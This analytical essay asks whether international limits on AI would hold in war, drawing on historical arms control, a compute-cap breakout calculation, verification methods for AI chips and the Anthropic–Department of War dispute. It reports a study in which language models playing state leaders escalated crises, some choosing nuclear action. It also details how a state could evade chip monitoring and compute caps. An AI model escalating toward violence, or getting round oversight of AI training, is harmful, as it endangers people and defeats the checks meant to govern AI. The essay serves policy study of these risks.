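Once one side has broken the rules, the ban on gas seems to restrain the two sides no better than the rules on bombing or conduct at sea. Morrow added the two sides' levels together, so that 2 is a perfect record and 8 the worst possible. Among pairs with at least one violator, the average was 4.17 for gas, 4.05 for conduct at sea and 3.85 for bombing. Gas has the best overall record because most wars never reach a first use. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if "no gas" was a focal point and "some gas" was not.

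Morrow then estimated how much each factor mattered with the others held constant. The subject of the rule made the most difference. Changing it from gas to the treatment of civilians, which had the worst record, lowered compliance by about one level. If both sides had ratified the treaty, a state's compliance also fell by about one level when the enemy went from full compliance to noncompliance. States responded to violations between 28 and 162 percent more strongly when both had ratified than when they had not. In Morrow's technical companion chapter, compliance on gas is significantly better than on bombing or at sea, and the latter two do not differ significantly. Several treaties covered war at sea, while no treaty devoted to bombing ever came into force, so having a treaty did not obviously improve compliance at sea.

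Violations also tended to come early and spread quickly. Morrow estimated that a state had about a 15 percent chance of breaking a given rule in the first month of a war, and about a five in six chance of breaking it within five days of its enemy doing so. The bombing of London and Berlin fits this pattern, but speed alone does not show that the second violation was a reprisal, because the American submarine order came just as quickly and was not a reprisal.

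Morrow attributes the ranking of subjects to how easily individuals can break each rule. Any soldier can kill a prisoner, but he cannot use gas unless his commanders issue it. Pilots and ship captains fall in between. This agrees with Scharre and Lamberth's point about central control. The evidence on simple boundaries is weaker. Morrow expected states to respond more strongly to clear violations than to legally doubtful ones, but found no such effect where both sides had ratified. Only ten of those cases were legally doubtful, too few to support a firm conclusion.

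He also found few signs that states retaliate on one subject for violations on another. This may help explain why Britain and Germany destroyed each other's cities without turning to gas. But states that behaved badly on gas, bombing or conduct at sea tended to behave badly on the other two as well, so the Second World War was unusual in combining restraint on gas with attacks on cities and merchant ships.

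The estimates show how much better states behaved over gas, but not why, because Morrow did not measure how useful each weapon was or what each military preferred. *Gaming the Laws of War*, Adam Chilton's review of the published book, adds that Morrow developed his theory largely from the two world wars and that wars between states have since become less common. Britain and Germany in the First World War are one of the pairs that Morrow's model fits worst, because they used far more gas than it predicts. Both countries entered the Second World War with large stocks of gas but did not use them against each other.

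## What AI agreements would limit, and how far the submarine comparison holds

The limits on submarines, bombing and gas all restricted their use. Proposals to restrain AI also include limits on development, some of which would bind companies as well as governments and cover civilian as well as military systems. The submarine rule is an obvious comparison for limits on the use of AI, but a much looser one for limits on its development.

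An AI model is a very large set of numbers that determines how a program responds to its input. In a training run, a developer's computers adjust those numbers, often for weeks or months, until the program performs well. Compute is the amount of computing work this takes, counted in arithmetic operations. A frontier model is one that is about as capable as any in existence, so the term covers different models each year. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) gives the UN definition of an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. Such a weapon does not need a frontier model, since a drone that attacks anything shaped like a tank could meet the definition with quite a small program.

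### Limits on use

The simplest limit on how AI is used concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Their statement defined no terms and included no way to check compliance. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is broader. It calls on militaries to keep their use of AI within international law, test their systems and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. More than fifty governments have endorsed it, but not China or Russia. Both documents are in effect, but neither is legally binding.

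Governments have agreed no rule specific to autonomous weapons, though they have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that bans blinding lasers. When its 128 parties held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But decisions under the convention require consensus, so a single state can block them. According to Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already covered such weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the conference's final report.

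The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker mandate. A group of government experts will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and only then will the parties decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the outcome. John Hay feared in 1899 that one powerful nation's dissent would weaken a ban. Under a consensus rule, such dissent can also stop the other nations from starting to write one.

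### Limits on development

No agreement in force between states limits the development of frontier AI. The most direct proposal, from Scher and colleagues (2025), would cap the compute that anyone may use to train an AI system. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts from this cap to study how such an agreement might end. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign it, and that none of them can switch off another's AI chips. A signatory would then comply mainly because a violation would damage its reputation.

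The other two prominent proposals of 2026 are less specific about states' obligations to each other. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published in July, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The tools are meant to make a limit possible, but the letter does not set one.

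In November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlined American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would let the government block risky training and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His plan would bind American companies whatever other countries did, so it would not depend on reciprocity the way a treaty does. But a government that feared falling behind might still want to repeal it.

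### The argument from analogy

Herbert Lin, who studies technology and security at Stanford, was already using the submarine comparison in 2017. The full argument is that the submarine rule collapsed in war for two reasons. It allowed some uses of a very useful weapon, and it protected merchant ships, a civilian class that the war made partly military. Advanced AI is also very useful, governments are discussing rules that would allow some uses of it, and the same companies and data centres serve both civilians and soldiers. Agreements on AI would therefore probably collapse in a war too.

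The strength of this argument depends on the limit in question. A government gives up very little by keeping humans in charge of nuclear launch, because handing the decision to a machine offers little military advantage and there are good reasons not to do it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models acted as leaders of rival states in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Those models are now old, but a 2025 study of twelve newer ones had similar results. In terms of military value, the nuclear statement is therefore more like the ban on gas than the submarine rule.

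Autonomous weapons are more like submarines. Stop Killer Robots says that armed forces are already using the technology on the battlefield, which makes a ban harder to get. The legal scholar Sean Watts, whose criteria Scharre and Lamberth summarise, found that states tend to resist regulation of weapons they have already built into their operations. A rule requiring human control may also be unworkable in the way the prize rules were. A drone whose operator must approve each target needs a working radio link, which enemies try to jam. If the link fails, the drone has to let the target go, as the submarine had to let the merchant ship pass. An army facing heavy jamming would have a strong incentive to let its drones choose targets themselves.

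Frontier models are useful for much more than war. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity rather than to a single weapon such as the submarine, and liken a ban on all AI to nineteenth-century states agreeing on "No industrialization". Britain could offer to give up its submarines because it would have been safer if no country had them. A country that stopped training larger models would give up scientific and economic gains as well as military ones, though under a cap it could keep using the models it already had. States are also often unsure how valuable a new technology will be, which Lamberth and Scharre think inclines them to keep the option open.

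The proposals also differ in how clearly they draw a boundary. "A human decides" is almost as simple as "no gas", but it does not cover the advice the human receives. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the Pentagon's strategy for linking its forces in one network includes nuclear command and control, and relies on AI to analyse incoming information. A president with a few minutes to act on an AI system's assessment would still control the decision, at least formally. A clear boundary is even harder to draw for autonomous weapons. The Red Cross wants rules that preserve "meaningful human control", a phrase that could prove as elastic as "merchant vessel". One government might think an operator has meaningful control if he approves a list of targets in the morning, while another might require him to approve each shot.

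A compute cap is much clearer, because a training run either exceeds it or does not. The naval treaty's definition of a capital ship by tonnage was clear in the same way. But the cap may gradually stop measuring what the parties care about. Finke points out that better training data and algorithms would keep improving AI below the cap, so every party could obey it and still build, more slowly, the systems it was supposed to prevent. The submarine rule, by contrast, prohibited the right thing but was impracticable.

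The comparison between merchant ships and civilian AI is weaker than it first appears, because the submarine rule protected merchant ships, while a compute cap restricts data centres. When Britain armed its merchant ships, Germany could argue that they had lost their protection. But if a compute cap covers every training run above a certain size, a government gains nothing by calling a particular run civilian. The difficulty of separating civilian from military AI would matter a great deal if the agreement exempted some purposes, such as medical research, because a model trained for one purpose can often serve another.

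Fujimoto and Benz cite a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues for "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states would deter each other from seeking dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage any attempt. If this made data centres targets, a commercial one that also trained military models would be in much the same position as an armed merchant ship.

### Limits that bind before a war

The main objection to the analogy is that most proposals for frontier AI would take effect in peacetime, whereas the submarine rule mattered only once a war had started. The missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, support this objection, because their complicated rules applied in peacetime and many lasted for years. The last treaty, New START, expired in February 2026, more than fifty years after the first was signed.

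There are two reasons to expect a development limit to be more robust. First, complying with it does not require a captain to give up a target while someone is trying to kill him. Second, breaking it takes time. Stark's order of December 1941 could take effect as soon as a submarine's crew had decoded it, but a government that abandoned a compute cap would still have to carry out a training run before it gained anything. It might first have to build a data centre, and the fastest construction of a large one so far took about four months, according to Finke. Other countries could respond during this delay, which is called the breakout time. It would be shorter for a country that already had enough chips in commercial data centres, as the leading AI powers do.

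However, governments start preparing for a war long before it begins. Japan walked out of the London naval talks in January 1936, and the limits on warship tonnage lapsed at the end of that year, almost five years before Pearl Harbor. The United States also decided to abandon the submarine rule before the war, although it did not issue the order until the war began. Lamberth and Scharre mention two treaties, on missile defences and on intermediate-range missiles, that worked for a time and then collapsed when the United States and Russia were not at war with each other.

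Fear of this kind could be worse with AI. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. With a gap that small, the United States might worry that a short period of secret Chinese training would erase its lead, and China might worry that a cap would keep it permanently in second place. It is also hard to say when peacetime ends if a rival's large training run is already grounds for sabotage, as in the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues.

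The objection and the reply both seem right. An order to commanders in the field probably would not end a compute cap within hours of an attack, but the cap could fail years earlier, through cheating or withdrawal, if the parties came to expect a war. The tonnage limits and the missile treaties are therefore better guides to a compute cap than Article 22 is. Fujimoto and Benz mainly compare AI agreements to nuclear arms control, partly because it has the longest record of hostile superpowers reaching agreements they could verify. They concede that private companies are building AI, whereas governments built nuclear weapons, and that AI may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. The submarine comparison still holds fairly well for limits on autonomous weapons.

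### Anthropic and the Department of War

No AI agreement between states has yet gone through a war between its parties. The best recent evidence of how a military treats an AI limit it finds inconvenient comes from a commercial contract. Anthropic supplied its model Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies on terms that always prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history, most of which neither side disputed.

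The terms were otherwise looser than those for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two prohibitions and could not directly see how the military was using the model. In July 2025, with both prohibitions in place, the Department of War (as the Department of Defense now calls itself) awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

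That autumn the Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

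Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth made his formal determination on 3 March, and on 6 March the Department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic's case was partly technical. Amodei told the Department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also said that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible. He accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

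The Department argued that it could not depend on a supplier with a veto. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) summarises a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. The memorandum cited Anthropic's ability to change the model and said that one of the company's executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

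The Department would not promise to avoid two uses of AI that it said it did not want. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and that it did not want autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. The refusal is understandable, because a promise would have bound the Department in situations it could not foresee, and an outside company might have disputed whether it had kept the promise. But it is discouraging for anyone hoping that governments will readily accept limits on things they do not plan to do.

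Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August the California court set aside one of the designations. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair procedure. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court also thought that officials who feared sabotage would not have threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, or kept negotiating with it after the ban.

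On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. That designation rested on a broader law, and the majority held that the company's motives did not matter under it. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked.

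The designation before the appeals court was still in place in November. Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

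The dispute supports the view that fear of war can undo a limit before a war requires it, because the Department's argument was about operations that might fail in the future. War also affected the litigation. In April, the appeals court declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case, explaining that it would not lightly override the Department's judgment "during an active military conflict". A court asked to enforce an AI treaty against its own government in wartime might well show the same deference.

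The case is an imperfect test of an agreement between states. Anthropic was a supplier, not an enemy, so the Department had no reason to fear retaliation in kind. The limit also covered only one company's product, and Hegseth told Amodei that the Department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. The limit survived in a narrow sense, because Anthropic never removed it, but it stopped restraining the Department once the Department could buy from someone else. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would now risk the same designation if it asked for similar terms.

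## What verification can and cannot do once a crisis begins

Governments usually knew when a submarine had sunk one of their merchant ships. The ship failed to arrive or radioed for help, and survivors often described the attack. The submarine rule collapsed anyway, so detecting violations was not enough to save it.

A government that detects a breach may also need to prove it to others, and it needs time to respond before the violator benefits. The submarine rule helped little with either. Germany falsified logs and blamed mines, which left neutral governments with suspicions they could not prove. A torpedo attack is over almost as soon as anyone can detect it, so no monitoring could have given a useful warning.

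Limits on building weapons can give more warning of a violation. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, found that the interwar powers relied on spies and newspapers to check the limits on large warships. The British Admiralty thought inspectors "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring guns.

### Why states refuse inspectors

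Both sides in an arms race would be better off if they agreed on the same balance of power without the expense of racing. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse the inspections that would make this possible because inspectors learn about more than compliance. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. The usual explanation is that states fear secret cheating, since most weapons are harder to count than battleships, but Coe and Vaynman point out that a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

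Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. Let *τ* be the chance that the monitoring state detects secret arming in a given period. For a deal to hold, *τ* must be high enough to deter cheating. This minimum rises with how fast the first state could arm and how much it would gain by doing so. But the access needed to raise *τ* may also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war, which sets a maximum. Above that maximum, what the monitoring state could gain by attacking an opponent open to inspection, plus what the opponent could gain by expelling the inspectors and arming, exceeds the total value of peace to both states. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If inspection revealed nothing of military use, the two sides could always find a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

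If a state that wants to arm expels inspectors, it alerts the other side at once. In the model, expelling them makes sense only if the state fears that its opponent will exploit what the inspectors have seen.

Coe and Vaynman treat the value of arming and the value of information as fixed, but a crisis would change both. As war becomes more likely, a secret weapon is worth more, so the minimum inspection needed to deter cheating rises. Knowing where the enemy's bases are is also worth more, so the maximum inspection each side will tolerate falls. Two governments could therefore accept an inspection arrangement in calm years and reject it in a crisis, even if neither had cheated.

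Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. Inspectors had to examine this agency because it hid the weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he had weapons.

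Similar worries limited arms control between the world wars. Britain opposed inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would reveal how far its stocks of war material had run down. The United States feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about its defences in the Philippines.

Careful design can limit what inspections reveal. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. The 1987 treaty provided for more limited inspections. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked what left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A sensor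 could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

The theory is better at explaining which agreements states sign than which ones survive a war. In the model, the penalty for cheating is an arms race or a war. The submarine rule applied only after war had begun, when that penalty was no longer available.

### New START

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Inspectors stopped travelling in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it refused to let American inspectors return, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States.

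President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023. He said the West had helped Ukraine attack Russia's strategic bomber bases and now wanted to inspect Russian nuclear sites. He may have wanted to pressure Washington, but Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict his complaint. Russia said it would still observe the treaty's numerical limits. The United States stopped sharing most of its own data later that year, and the treaty expired in February 2026 after almost six years without an inspection.

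The war in Ukraine was enough to end nuclear inspections between the United States and Russia, even though the United States was only arming Ukraine and was not at war with Russia itself. The United States could still count Russian missile silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile. It therefore lost its best evidence of whether Russia was keeping to the warhead limit, although it did not report a large breach.

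New START had some of the strongest verification provisions of any arms control treaty. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the number of checks, the depth of access and whether inspections were automatic. New START's predecessor, START I, scored highest (58.69), followed by New START (56.84), the 1987 missile treaty (53.74) and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (48.82). None of the four still operates as designed. START I expired in 2009, and the United States left the Iran deal in 2018 and the missile treaty in 2019.

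The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and they measure a treaty's design, not how it worked in practice. New START would have scored the same in 2024, when inspectors could no longer use it, as in 2014.

### The Uppsala treaty data

The scores draw on a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which covers arms control agreements since 1817. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues used the same database to sort 128 agreements into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body can check what states report. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, they can only raise concerns with each other, and at the lowest there is no oversight. Nearly 40 percent of the agreements were at the lowest level, more than at any other. States made 17 agreements with independent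 verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

These figures come from a two-day research event in April 2026, and the coding has some problems. A heading in the study refers to 40 percent of regulated *weapons*, but the researchers counted agreements, so a minor regional pact counts as much as the treaty banning chemical weapons. The definition of the highest level also does not fit some of the treaties given as examples of it. The SALT agreements of the 1970s relied on each superpower's own satellites, and New START relied on the two countries' own inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, using the same database, found that treaties between two states used the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time.

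An agreement without oversight provisions may still be easy to check. The Washington naval treaty provided for no inspections, but spies could count battleships. The 40 percent figure covers only what governments wrote into their agreements. It does not measure how often governments complied, or whether agreements with oversight lasted longer in a crisis.

Wan and colleagues conclude from the history that independent verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. Coe and Vaynman argue nearly the opposite, that good enough monitoring makes trust unnecessary. The 1987 missile treaty supports Coe and Vaynman's view. Its inspections became acceptable after negotiators reduced what inspectors could see and Soviet leaders decided the remaining risk was small.

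### Six ways to check on AI

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of checking an agreement on AI training into four tasks. Verifiers would have to confirm that a state used its declared chips as it claimed, that the resulting models meet the rules, that its declared data centres did no undeclared work, and that it has no hidden data centres. A state that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught, so the whole system is about as reliable as its weakest check.

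One proposal has six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks for projects that use thousands of chips over several months. One layer relies on security features inside the AI chips, which would sign records of the code and data the chips had run. This would give the clearest view of what a chip did, but such features have a poor record. In 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant technologies of the chipmakers Intel and AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip has left the factory, and replacing four million leading chips might cost $120 billion.

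Two layers use separate devices that technicians could attach to existing chips. Network taps would record samples of the data that chips exchange. Sensors would measure power use and other physical signs of activity, and a secure computer would repeat random parts of a declared training run to check whether the results matched. Because these devices observe chips from outside, they leave a margin of error within which a small violation could go undetected.

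The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies, all of which depend on people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, so a secret project of that size would have many potential witnesses. But the number may fall as AI does more of the work. Baker and colleagues count satellite images only as a supplement, because a state could hide a data centre underground or disguise it as another kind of building.

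Any such system needs lists of data centres, which an enemy could use to choose targets. Baker and colleagues acknowledge the risk but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because each superpower also had submarines at sea that the other could not easily find, so it could still retaliate if it lost its bases. Countries have no obvious equivalent reserve for large data centres, although satellites can often find those centres even without a list.

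The danger would be greatest if governments expected AI to decide the balance of power. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, consider a race to build a system far more capable than humans at almost everything. They assume for the sake of argument that the winner could disable its rivals' nuclear deterrents. A rival might then attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman think states could verify an agreement banning such a project because it would look very different from civilian AI. Their claim is doubtful if the same data centres can do both kinds of work.

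### Chips that refuse to run

All six layers are ways to find out what a state has done, but hardware could also restrict what it can do. In *Part III* of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a security processor sealed in with each AI chip. In one version, the processor only reports what the chip is doing, and the owner can stop the reports at any time. In another, it blocks forbidden work, either by following fixed rules or by requiring an operating licence that someone else must renew.

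Baker and colleagues assume that a state is trying, honestly or not, to prove its compliance. In a crisis it might stop trying. It might expel inspectors or cut communications, and it might seize data centres from the companies or foreign owners that run them. Each method's requirements suggest how it would fare:

| Method | Inspectors expelled | Communications cut | Data centres seized |
|---|---|---|---|
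| Security features in chips | Chips keep records, but nobody can check them for tampering | Records do not reach the other side | The new holder can tamper with the chips |
| Network taps | The owner can disconnect them | Logs wait for someone to collect them | The new holder can disconnect them |
| Power and other sensors | The owner can disconnect them | Readings wait for someone to collect them | The new holder can disconnect them |
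| Whistleblowers | They lose regular contact with inspectors but may still leak | Reporting becomes slower and riskier | Staff who leave may still report |
| Interviews | They end | They continue only in person | They probably end |
| National intelligence | It continues | It continues, with fewer sources | It continues |
| Chips with fixed rules | They hold until someone breaks the seal | They hold | They hold until someone breaks the seal |
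| Chips with renewable licences | They stop when the licence expires, unless someone breaks the seal | They stop, even if the owner has complied | They stop when the licence expires, unless someone breaks the seal |

National intelligence is the only method of finding out what a state has done that clearly survives all three events, because it never needed the other side's cooperation. It is better at raising suspicion than at proving a breach, since agencies often cannot reveal their sources and other governments may not believe them. It can also be wrong. Coe and Vaynman write that American intelligence agencies relied almost entirely on presumption when they concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons.

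Expelling inspectors is itself a warning. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, as nuclear inspectors can. This would save time, but Saddam's refusal to cooperate would then have counted as a violation even though he did not have the weapons he was suspected of hiding.

Licences are the only method in the table that could stop a whole data centre after the inspectors have left. They would also let an enemy shut down a country's AI during a war by withholding the licences, or perhaps by cutting the cable that carries them. Few governments would accept that. Baker and colleagues describe a milder arrangement in which the country's own chips issue the licences and the other side only watches. This removes the enemy's veto, but nothing restrains the country once the watchers have gone. Fixed rules avoid both problems, but they become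 outdated as AI improves unless the parties can still agree to change them.

Every version depends on the seal around the chip. Aarne and Petrie accept that early seals would not withstand an owner with unlimited access, so inspectors would have to check a random sample of chips for damage. Once a government has expelled the inspectors, its engineers have that access and can work openly. A seal would then delay them, but nobody can know in advance for how long.

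Some compromised chips might also leave the factory unnoticed. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one in every thousand finished devices. If an attacker slipped in 1,000 compromised ones, there would be about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of testing at least one of them. Powerful chips made before any agreement have no security processor. Governments could register most of them, but Aarne and Petrie doubt anyone could prove that no secret government data centre exists.

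### How much warning a breakout gives

We can estimate how long a government would need to break a compute cap once it decides to. Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, and a government has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 40 percent of their top speed.

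100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Other governments would have less than 29 days to respond, because they first have to notice the run. Suppose that this takes them 10 days:

| Situation | Length of the run | Time left to respond |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 29 days | 19 days |
| The government also has 50,000 hidden chips | 19 days | 9 days |
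| Better algorithms produce an equally capable model with half the operations | 14 days | 4 days |
| Hidden chips and better algorithms | 10 days | None |

A run half the size would also fall below the cap, which is the weakness Finke pointed out. The parties would therefore have to keep lowering the cap to limit the same capability.

A government could also begin the forbidden run early. If it secretly diverted 5 percent of its declared chips' work for a year, within the sensors' margin of error, it would complete about 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly two-thirds of the run. If it could then continue with all its chips, it would finish in another 11 days. A margin of error that matters little in any one week can therefore use up most of the warning time over a year.

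An operating licence would have to be short to interrupt the run. By the same arithmetic, chips with a fresh 30-day licence could finish the whole run before the licence expired, while a seven-day licence would let them complete about a quarter of it.

Breakouts could be slower than in this example. Hidden chips may be scattered across poorly connected sites, equipment fails, and the government would still have to test the model and put it to military use. Breakouts could also be faster. Baker and colleagues noted that developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, and 500,000 chips of the same kind as in the example would finish in under six days.

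Violations will also become easier as factories produce more and better chips. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification can keep a particular capability out of reach indefinitely. They see its role as overseeing the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Limits on chip production could give governments more time, but would place a heavy burden on civilian users.

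Limits on how armed forces use AI may allow no such warning. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that inspectors could check a weapon's physical features, such as its size and payload, instead of its software. That might work for a ban on large autonomous aircraft. It would not help much with a drone that is legal only if an operator approves each target, because an army could remove that requirement with a software update after the inspectors left.

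## When the threat of retaliation is enough to preserve a limit

An inspector or a satellite can show that a government has broken a limit, but another government still has to punish the breach. Enemies at war have no court that could act in time and little trade left to cut off, so the injured side usually responds by breaking the limit too. Britain, France and the Soviet Union announced this penalty in advance in their reservations to the ban on gas. Fear of reprisal is the main restraint in wartime according to Scharre and Lamberth, but it did little to preserve the submarine rule. The repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model from game theory, helps explain the difference between the two cases.

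### Restraint as a repeated game

Suppose two governments have agreed on a limit. In each round, say a month, each of them keeps it or breaks it without knowing what the other will do. A government's payoff for the round depends on both choices:

| | The other side keeps the limit | The other side breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the limit** | R (mutual restraint) | S (restraint alone) |
| **Break the limit** | T (cheating alone) | P (mutual violation) |

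This is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. In a single round, each government does better by breaking the limit whatever the other does. Both therefore break it and get P, although both would have preferred R.

Repetition can change this, because a government can make its future conduct depend on what the other side has done. The harshest way is permanent retaliation, in which a government keeps the limit until the other side breaks it, then never keeps it again. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with this one. The round after that has a weight of δ², and so on.

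1. If both sides keep the limit for good, each gets R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).
2. A government that cheats now gets T once and P ever after, which is T + δP/(1 − δ).
3. Restraint pays at least as well if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).
4. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP.
5. Rearranging gives δ(T − P) ≥ T − R, so δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The limit can hold if each government cares at least half as much about next month as about this one.

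A war might raise the value of cheating alone to 9, because a sudden advantage could now decide a battle. The threshold becomes (9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.75. War can also lower δ, since a government that expects to lose has less reason to care about later rounds. If it would give next month a weight of 0.95 in peacetime, but now sees a one in four chance of defeat before then, its δ is 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71. That would have been more than enough under the first set of payoffs, but it is below the new threshold of 0.75.

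Slow detection has a similar effect. If cheating goes unnoticed for *k* rounds, the cheater collects T in each one, and the same steps give δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With the first set of payoffs and *k* = 3, δ has to be at least 0.79 instead of 0.5.

The model fits gas and submarines fairly well. Gas achieved little against troops with masks, so T was only slightly above R, which put the threshold close to zero. At sea, Germany had little to fear from retaliation, so it may have preferred mutual violation to mutual restraint. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 4, the threshold is 2, which no government can reach because δ cannot exceed 1. But nobody can measure these payoffs directly, and it is easy to choose numbers afterwards that produce the known result.

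### A lead that lasts

So far the cheat's advantage has ended as soon as the other side responded. Suppose instead that cheating has a chance *q* of winning a lasting lead worth 5 a round, and otherwise leads to mutual violation, worth 1 a round. Each later round is then worth 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q on average. With the first set of payoffs and δ = 0.9:

Keeping the limit: 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30

Cheating: 5 + 0.9 × (1 + 4q) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 14 + 36q

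Cheating yields more if 14 + 36*q* > 30, or *q* > 16/36 (about 0.44). If war also raises T to 9, the threshold for *q* drops to 0.33.

Patience helps much less here than in the basic game. Even as δ approaches 1, the highest value of *q* at which restraint survives rises only to 0.5, because a more patient government also places more value on a lead that lasts for years.

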